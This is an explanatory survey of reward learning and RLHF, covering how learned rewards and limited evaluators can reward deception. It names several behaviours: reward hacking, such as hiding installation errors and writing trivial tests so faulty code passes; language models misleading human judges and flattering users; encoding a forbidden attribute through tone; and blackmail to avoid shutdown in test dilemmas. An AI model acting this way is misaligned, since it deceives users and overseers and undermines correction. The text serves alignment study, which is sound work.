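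Some answers to the ethical question cannot be expressed as rewards. ParetoUD is an example. Suppose that plan A is 10 points better than inaction for the original self and 5 points worse for the altered self, and that plan B is the reverse. Each plan fails the test because it leaves one self worse off than inaction would. A coin flip between them passes because it is on average 2.5 points better than inaction for both selves. But no score for complete histories can rank the coin flip above both plans, for the same reason that none could express the limit on average deception.

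### What counts as doing nothing?

Three of the eight objectives and the definition of influence depend on the inaction policy. For many systems, such as a news feed that has to show something, it is unclear what that policy would be. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a feed that ranks posts by votes would probably show it by default, and they describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

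The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a system. Suppose Bob's previous app showed him conspiracy theories at every step, and the designer takes that as the baseline. A new system that shows him none then counts as influencing him. ParetoUD accepts only the policy of continuing to show them at every step, because the altered Bob would judge anything less to be worse.

A baseline without the system may also be bad for the person, as it is for Diana, who would stay on the couch. Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction policy as a tool for theoretical analysis, and sensibly advise designers to be especially careful wherever it is hard to define. The policy is hard to define for feeds and chatbots, where influence is also hardest to avoid, so objectives designed to prevent influence are least reliable there.

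### Limits on how a system may change people

Later work mostly accepts that systems will change people and tries to say which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in real situations. They propose that a system should instead maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

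- Inner coherence: the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person isn't too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: the beliefs that shape those preferences don't become less accurate on average.
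- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate and the nudge doesn't change Diana's. It does this by adding a fact that the DR-MDP left out. Reflective endorsement can't distinguish the two cases, because it uses the person's final preferences and Bob is delighted after being changed. A drug that made someone content without misleading them could pass both constraints, so bounded influence would have to rule it out.

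Bounded influence also has a weakness. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the average preferences under the system's policy and the average under the baseline. A system that was as likely to push someone far to the political left as equally far to the right could leave that average unchanged. The definition based on natural reward evolution would detect this, because it compares all the probabilities.

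The proposal still needs a baseline, but this doesn't have to be inaction. For a teaching system, it might be what a human tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction, and that alignment remains underdetermined without further moral commitments. They also don't specify how large each limit should be. The constraints are therefore best seen as a list of decisions a designer has to make.

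*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that some apparent changes of mind are only inconsistency. It suggests weighting earlier and later answers differently when a change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when it is random. Both remedies require knowing why someone's answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose norms are shifting.

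Another approach is to involve the person while the change is happening. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, argues that a personal AI adviser should reason together with its user and point out conflicts between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behaviour. He intends this to protect users from having their values hijacked. This approach would help Diana, who could explain on a good day how she wants the trainer to treat her on a bad one.

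It is less clear that it would help someone like Bob. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a system that leads its users to see covert influence as legitimate persuasion rather than manipulation. Such users could take part in every decision and approve each one. A designer could guard against this by asking people for their rules before they first use the system and holding it to those rules, but that would bring back the lock-in of initial reward.

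## Does a restricted class of rewards hide manipulation from a reward learner?

A reward learner infers a reward function from people's choices or ratings, but the designer decides which rewards it may consider, such as only those that depend on the current state. If no reward in that class can capture people's objections to lying, the learner may learn one that doesn't penalize lying. The same thing can happen if the people giving feedback don't notice the lies, or if the learner has the wrong model of how people choose. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to study them separately.

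### Learning from comparisons

In the most common method, a person (the evaluator) looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. The learner then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. For this it needs a model of how people choose, which is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B))))

If A's return, G, is 1 higher than B's, the evaluator picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88% of the time. In this model, evaluators make fewer mistakes as the difference grows. The last step of the process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to train an agent on the learned reward.

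A learner can also use the formula to infer returns from choices. If it knows that evaluators pick A 73% of the time, it can work out that A's return is 1 higher. With unlimited comparisons, it can find every trajectory's return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. This guarantee assumes that evaluators see everything that happens, that they choose as the model predicts, and that the right reward is in the class the learner considers.

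### What the learner finds when nothing fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the last assumption fails, the learner finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest on average to the real ones. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average weights each pair of options by how often evaluators compare it, so the fit is best for pairs they compare often and can be very poor for the rest.

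The volunteer who wants an assistant to ask for consent after telling the truth, but to stop after a lie, shows how poor the best fit can be. Suppose evaluators share the volunteer's values and compare conversations that begin the same way, one ending with consent and the other without it. After the truth, asking is worth 1 more than stopping, so 73% of evaluators prefer it. After a lie, it is worth 1 less, so only 27% do. A Markov reward must use the same difference in both cases, because the truth and the lie lead to the same state. If 95% of the pairs begin with the truth, the best fit is a difference of 0.89, which predicts that 71% of evaluators prefer asking. This is close to the actual 73% after the truth but far from the 27% after a lie. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change the prediction.

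These comparisons also never pair an honest conversation with a dishonest one, so they contain no information about whether lying is worse than telling the truth. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data a learner needs depends on how well the comparisons connect the options and how clearly people prefer one option in a pair to the other.

### What each restriction hides

Ratings make it easier to compare classes of reward. Suppose evaluators rate each whole conversation exactly as the volunteer values it. Of the conversations they rate, 95% begin with the truth. Half of these end in consent, as do half of the others. The learner picks the reward with the smallest average squared error, and γ is 1.

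| Conversation | Share of ratings | True value | State-only reward | Reward that also sees the first act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, then consent | 47.5% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Truth, then stop | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Lie, then consent | 2.5% | −1 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Lie, then stop | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

The state-only reward depends only on whether the volunteer consented. Among the conversations that end in consent, 95% have a value of 1 and 5% have a value of −1, so the reward for consent is their average, 0.9, however the assistant obtained it.

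This state-only reward is off by more than 0.1 in only one conversation out of 40, but an agent trained on it will look for whatever produces the most consent. Suppose 60% of volunteers are willing to sign after an honest description and 90% after a lie, and the others walk away, which counts as stopping. Under the state-only reward, lying is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and honesty is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Their true values are −0.9 and 0.6.

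Changing the mix of ratings doesn't solve the problem. If most of the consent that evaluators see comes after the assistant tells the truth, consent gets a positive score, and lying scores higher than honesty because it produces more consent. If most of it comes after a lie, consent gets a negative score, and the assistant has a reason to recruit nobody.

A Markov reward that also depends on the first act penalizes lying heavily. It gives honesty a value of 0.59 and lying −0.14, so a well-trained assistant tells the truth. The reward is wrong only after a lie, when it gives consent −0.05 and stopping −0.95. An assistant that has lied would therefore press for consent, which the volunteer doesn't want. For a system that rarely lies, the state-only restriction is a much more serious problem than the Markov restriction, because it hides the lie itself and not just how the lie and the request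 combine.

### When the evaluator misses the lie

So far, the evaluators have recognized every lie. If they miss enough lies and rate the resulting consent as highly as honest consent, even a learner that remembers the whole conversation will favour lying. A reward machine does the same when its lie detector misses too many lies. No choice of reward class can correct this, because the ratings are wrong.

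*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem separately from the choice of reward class. In its model, the true reward depends on the state alone, so a state-only learner has the right reward in its class. The learner gets unlimited comparisons from evaluators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. However, the evaluators see only observations, such as a log file, which may leave out part of the state. They form a belief about what probably happened and compare the returns they expect. The learner wrongly assumes that they saw the full state, so it learns each trajectory's apparent return, which is the return an evaluator would expect after seeing the observations. Training then maximizes the average apparent return.

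In the main example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs it. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. The assistant loses 5 points for a failed attempt and 1 more for hiding the failure. It can hide a failure by adding a short instruction to its command to suppress error messages. If nothing about CUDA appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

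In the table's first case, the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it works one time in ten, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the driver | Case 1: actual return | Case 1: apparent return | Case 2: actual return | Case 2: apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
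| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to evaluators. An evaluator who sees an error knows that the return is −4, whereas one who sees nothing expects −2. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy meets their definition if its apparent return is higher than that of a reference policy, here the best policy, and evaluators overestimate its return by more than they overestimate the reference policy's. Unlike the definition of deception based on causal games, this one doesn't require the system to intend anything.

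In the second case, the assistant should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a silent log that it rates stopping very poorly. The assistant therefore attempts the installation and shows the errors, which proves that it isn't hiding anything but loses 3.5 points compared with stopping. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its return but lowers the actual return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

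More suspicion therefore isn't a general remedy. It would help in the first case only if the evaluator thought that more than five in six silent logs meant a hidden failure, and in the second case that much suspicion causes the problem.

### Why one of the two failures must occur

The argument is short. Let the overestimation error be the average amount by which evaluators overrate a policy's trajectories, counting 0 for those they don't overrate, and define the underestimation error in the same way. For any policy,

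apparent return − actual return = overestimation error − underestimation error

Suppose training finds a policy that has the highest apparent return but not the highest actual return, and the policy with the highest actual return doesn't have the highest apparent return. Apparent return minus actual return is then larger for the trained policy than for the truly best one. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.

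The errors can also concern things the system doesn't control. In other examples, Lang and colleagues show that a policy may hide bad luck or give up reward to reveal good luck. The discrepancy would disappear if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because they could work out its average return without looking at the log. But evaluators who knew that much would have little need to compare trajectories.

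The numbers come from small models with simulated evaluators, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Real evaluators also don't calculate expected returns over every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues regard their assumptions as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early real case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave good feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

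### What remains unknown even with the right model of the evaluator

A learner that knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by treating good feedback on a silent log as a judgement about what the evaluator thought had happened. This isn't enough in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the feedback. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a return of 11 for each fits the feedback perfectly, but so do −89 for success with error messages on and 111 for success with them suppressed. A learner that settled on the second pair would train the assistant to suppress error messages.

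Lang and colleagues describe exactly which returns a learner can't tell apart. Let Γ be the operation that turns a state-only reward into returns, and B the operation that turns returns into what the evaluator expects after each sequence of observations. Apart from a constant, two returns produce the same feedback if and only if their difference is in

ker B ∩ im Γ

The ambiguity is the set of all functions of trajectories that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs (ker B) and are the return of some state-only reward (im Γ). If it contains only the zero function, the feedback determines the true return.

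Because of the second condition, restricting the class of rewards can help the learner. In another example, the assistant has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful installation leaves no message, so a silent log could mean success, worth 6, or that the assistant never tried, worth 1. The feedback again reveals only an average of the two. But the states the assistant passes through when it never tries all occur in other trajectories whose logs are unambiguous. A state-only learner can use the feedback on those trajectories to calculate the return of not trying, and then the return of success. A learner that allowed any score for each complete trajectory couldn't do this.

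In simulations, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs. In all four settings, the ordinary version failed to find the best policy. The informed version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth setting, the first CUDA case, the informed version still hid errors. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned return. The learner's own view may also be limited, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies that case.

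Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of states, so in their later work Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of a few features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. The return is a weighted sum of a trajectory's features and doesn't have to split into rewards for individual steps. An evaluator's feedback depends on which features they believe are present.

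In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which has a flaw she doesn't notice. Since she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a return that rewards flaws fits the ratings as well as the true return does. Adding a fifth piece, with a flaw she does notice, solves the problem even though she still misses the other flaw. By the same reasoning, for a learner to find out how much evaluators mind lies, the evaluators would only have to catch some of them, but the learner would have to know which ones.

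That last requirement is demanding. Lang and Forré relax it by allowing the learner to use a broader model, as long as it can represent everything the correct one can. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one. If it leaves no ambiguity, the learner still finds the true return. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

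### Mistaking a means for an end

Evaluators can also be wrong about what will happen next. They often compare short clips, and their preference may depend on how they expect each clip to continue. The standard method adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores these expectations.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible and gets a reward of −1 for each step on the way. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows two steps. The standard method adds up the rewards in each clip, −1 for A and −2 for B, and predicts that people prefer A. But someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end would probably prefer B, while someone who thinks the robot can leave there and reappear on the right would prefer A.

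An alternative method scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. This takes expectations into account but assumes that they are correct. If an evaluator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, and the learner knows it doesn't, the learner concludes that the left edge must be valuable in itself. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

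Here r is the reward and V is what the evaluator expects to follow the clip's last state, s_T. The learner estimates both, so the false belief about the grid is captured in V, and r stays correct. The paper proves that, under two axioms, if r and V together reproduce someone's choices between clips, r alone correctly ranks that person's long-run prospects, even if V is inaccurate.

One of the theorem's axioms is that some Markov reward expresses the person's preferences, so the theorem doesn't cover the volunteer, whose preference no such reward expresses. It also doesn't cover an evaluator who has missed a lie, because it concerns false beliefs about the future and the evaluator's false belief is about the past.

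Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage confusing r with V can do. In their three-state example, an agent usually waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0 and can only occasionally move to an intermediate state. The intermediate state has a reward of −1 and leads to a goal state with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state.

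Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent's attempts to leave the ordinary state succeed 1% of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Evaluators like to see the agent in the intermediate state because the goal comes next, so the learner might give that state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the agent earns 1 per step by staying there forever and about 0.21 per step by completing the cycle, so it stays. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest of any policy.

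Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of confusion between r and V, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also show that the standard method can cause the confusion. If evaluators compare single steps from the same starting state, they can distinguish the two clips only by what they expect from the next state. The method then learns V and treats it as the reward.

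A volunteer's trust could be such an intermediate state. Evaluators may approve when a volunteer trusts the assistant because they expect trust to lead to an informed decision. If the learner treats trust as valuable in itself, the assistant has a reason to keep winning it, by flattery if that works, and no reason to move on to the decision. This is only an illustration. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers one simple environment and that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real ones. As in the CUDA example, the true reward depends only on the state, so the choice of reward class doesn't cause the problem.

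### Do richer classes of reward help?

If the reward class is the problem, the obvious remedy is to give the learner a memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) was an early attempt to use labels on whole trajectories to learn rewards that depend on history. In multiple instance learning, each label applies to a group of items, and the learner has to work out which items account for it. Similarly, a learner given only a low rating for a conversation has to work out which steps were responsible.

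*Preference Transformer* (2023) learns from comparisons instead. It uses a transformer, a kind of neural network designed for sequences, to calculate a reward for each step, which can depend on earlier steps. It also weights each step by importance and predicts people's choices from the weighted sum of the rewards. Agents trained with rewards learned from real human preferences solved navigation, locomotion and robotic manipulation tasks. Such a learner could in principle give consent a reward of 1 after the truth and −1 after a lie, though success on these tasks is only indirect evidence that it would.

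*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human evaluator with a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task. The automaton ranks pairs of trajectories, for example by how many subgoals the agent has completed in the right order. The learner then infers a reward that depends on both the environment's state and the automaton's state. The method outperformed reward machines and methods based on temporal logic in grid worlds and continuous environments. It also provably finds a nearly optimal policy if the rankings are consistent, the reward class is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently.

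This is good evidence that an agent can learn a history-dependent reward from comparisons. However, as with a hand-written reward machine, someone has to build the automaton first.

Memory also increases the amount of data a learner needs. Of 200 ratings in the consent example, only five would be for a lie followed by consent. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of those five has a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.10 for the 95 ratings of consent after the truth. Five ratings are probably enough to learn that the value is negative. But if the reward can depend on ten yes-or-no facts about the conversation as well as on whether it ended in consent, there are 2,048 kinds of conversation, and 10,000 ratings would average fewer than five per kind. A neural network can generalize between similar conversations, so it needs less data, but it may treat an unusual lie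 like an honest remark.

A richer class can also reproduce the evaluators' mistakes more faithfully. Suppose half of all lies are false statements, which evaluators always catch, and half are misleading omissions, which they never catch. If the reward depends only on whether the assistant lied, consent after a lie scores the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. Lying is then worth 0 and honesty 0.6, so the assistant tells the truth. A reward that distinguishes the two kinds of lie scores consent after an omission at 1. If omissions also leave 90% of volunteers willing to sign, an omission is worth 0.9, more than honesty, so the assistant misleads them. The coarser reward produces better behaviour here only by accident, but a designer still can't assume that a richer class is safer.

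Choosing better comparisons may help more than enlarging the class. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written and learn a correction to it:

new reward = written reward + g(s, a, s')

The method trains an agent on the current reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, so any exploit the agent has found appears in the comparisons. When people disagree with the written reward's ranking, the method tends to lower the score of the behaviour they rejected and changes the reward as little as possible elsewhere. On benchmarks designed to provoke such exploits, it matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

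The correction depends only on the latest transition, so the repaired reward is still Markov if the original was. In the volunteer example, a designer might start with a reward of 1 for consent. The trained assistant would lie, because lying produces more consent, and evaluators would compare its conversations with honest ones. A correction of −2 for lying would then give the flat dislike of lies, which solves only part of the problem and depends on evaluators recognizing the lies in the conversations they compare.

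## Do these limits affect the reward models that train language models?

In the volunteer example, most of the trouble arose because the state left out how the assistant had won the volunteer's agreement. A language model's state contains far more of the past, so the results about memory matter less. But the rewards that train language models lack other information that objections to deception depend on.

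### What "state" means for a language model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from comparisons practical for complex tasks such as Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips of one or two seconds. The learned reward for each step depended on a single observation and action or, in the Atari games, on the last four observations. Christiano and colleagues noted that a recurrent neural network could make the reward depend on everything the agent had observed.

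Developers of language models generally choose something close to that last option. Their reward model is a neural network that usually gives one score to the whole conversation, including the latest reply. The state is then all the text so far, which amounts to state augmentation with the full history. It can therefore score consent after a lie differently from consent after the truth. But the model still scores one conversation at a time, so it can't express limits on averages or objections that depend on several possible runs.

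However, even a whole conversation can lack the information that an objection depends on. Suppose a patient asks about an operation, and the assistant answers that most people recover within a month. The text doesn't show whether she takes this as a rough average or as a promise. It ends before the operation, so it doesn't show whether she later regrets having it. It also doesn't show whether the assistant gave that answer because it is true or because reassuring answers earned high ratings in training.

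### Evaluators who miss what is in front of them

Even facts that are in the text affect the reward only if the people who compare replies notice them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding attention to the Bradley–Terry formula. If p is the probability that an evaluator prefers the first reply,

log(p / (1 − p)) = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the first reply would seem after careful thought, β is the attention the evaluator gives to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring familiar formats. Suppose η is 0 and Δ is 2 for an honest reply compared with a misleading one. With full attention (β = 1), 88% of evaluators prefer the honest reply. If the misleading reply's flaw is hard to spot and β is 0.1, only 55% do. A reply with a Δ of only 0.2 would also get 55% with full attention, and the standard method treats the two cases as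 the same small difference.

When evaluators notice some qualities more easily than others, the overall ranking can be wrong even if the majority prefers the better reply in every pair. Suppose reply A is accurate but plain, B is polished but slightly misleading, and C is clumsy and wrong. Evaluators compare each pair 100 times. Errors are hard to notice, so A beats B only 52 times and C only 55 times. Polish is easy to notice, so B beats C 73 times. B therefore has 121 total wins and A has 107. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry method ranks replies by total wins, so it puts the misleading reply first.

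Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes differed from what any single set of scores would predict by more than chance would explain. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but so would differences in taste among voters.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real evaluators on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, and the students could write and run their own tests.

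The researchers trained two models on the questions, one with a reward learned from judgements on that task and the other with a reward learned from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with simple tests.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
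|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

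The judges had the passage or the program in front of them, so they lacked time or skill, not information. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Both rewards depend on the same text, so the difference came from the quality of the judgements, not the class of rewards. The models were much weaker than current ones, and stronger models could be either more accurate or more persuasive.

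### Users who approve of the wrong reply

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. This is much like the earlier example of an assistant that hid a failed installation.

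In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information about each user, and similar targeting appeared even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. A system can therefore use the same information to adapt to people and to find those who are easiest to manipulate.

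Two remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead.

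Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers may not reveal the missing reasons. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model do this, its reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. A reward model that took this reasoning as input might therefore reward a harmful reply because it came with a convincing justification.

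These experiments used artificial users, but a related problem soon affected real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

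OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to go ahead. Because this was not a controlled experiment, and changes to memory and the training data may also have contributed, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward mattered. But flattery is fully visible in a conversation, so a reward model given the full text would still have the same problem if users approved of the flattery.

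Some newer models still behave deceptively. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is or whether reward models caused it.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

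If people give misleading ratings because they don't know what will happen next, a designer can show them the consequences first. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate these consequences, since waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that result.

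Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the resolution she needs and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant falsely tells her that it does. If she is 90% sure this is true, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the assistant highly. With hindsight, she knows the value is −1 and rates the assistant poorly. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't bias them in its favour, because the simulated facts about the television don't depend on what the assistant told her.

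The researchers trained models on ratings from a larger language model and then tested them with 200 people. Half talked to a model trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on hindsight ratings. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the model about products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
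|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with both models before they learned the result. This is good evidence that people can miss serious deception when they rate a model immediately, and that learning the consequences can correct their ratings, at least in a simple shop with one requirement. The improvement also extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

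But hindsight shows raters only the results, and people can object to a lie even when it turns out well. If the assistant invents a shortage to hurry the customer into buying a television that suits her perfectly, the simulation shows a satisfied owner and the lie earns a high rating. Participants in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have learned if a lie had put them off a good product. A designer could make the simulation reveal the lie as well, but would first need a way to detect it.

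### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep later results out of the reward. Ordinary training credits an action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits it with

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can think far ahead but must not use what actually happened.

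In the volunteer example, ordinary training favoured lies that evaluators couldn't recognize, because lying led to more consent. Under MONA, the only reward for the description is the overseer's approval. An overseer who can't tell the lie from the truth would approve of both equally, so MONA can remove the incentive for a lie that nobody detects. It fails if the overseer finds the false description more impressive than the true one.

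Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two language-model tasks and a small grid world. In the coding task, a model first wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad programs passed, whereas with MONA it received less measured reward but wrote better programs. In the grid world, the agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

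In the third task, a model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time. Using nationality therefore improves the measured result, but the designers forbid it, which is a clear process objection. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and its decisions followed the tone. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

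The researchers then let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten text. The model went back to conveying nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback, including the kind that Liang and colleagues use.

The two sets of results are compatible. Deception in the shop led to bad purchases, so information about results exposed it, whereas the forbidden route in the loan task led to better results, so judging by results rewarded it. Hindsight therefore suits cases in which people object to a process because it harms them, while approval of each step suits cases in which they object to a process even when it works.

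Approval can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its high rating in a single step. Chatbots trained on ratings of individual replies are already optimized one step at a time, so MONA would probably not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o. MONA is more relevant to systems that take many actions in a row, but it prevents them from learning good strategies that an overseer can't recognize in advance. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it mainly for much more capable ones.

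### Teaching the reasons

Neither hindsight nor approval gives a model the reasons people object to something. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether explanations help. The paper measured how often Claude, Anthropic's language model, behaved badly in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

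They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples by instructing a model to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. These explanations were part of the reply, not the model's private reasoning. The best version of this training reduced the rate to about 3%.

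The researchers also tried choosing the training examples with the preference model that Anthropic was using in RLHF. This worked even worse than choosing examples just because the assistant behaved well. They think the preference model had a poor sense of what good behaviour looks like in such dilemmas. If they are right, a reward model can have the complete record of what an assistant did and still judge it badly.

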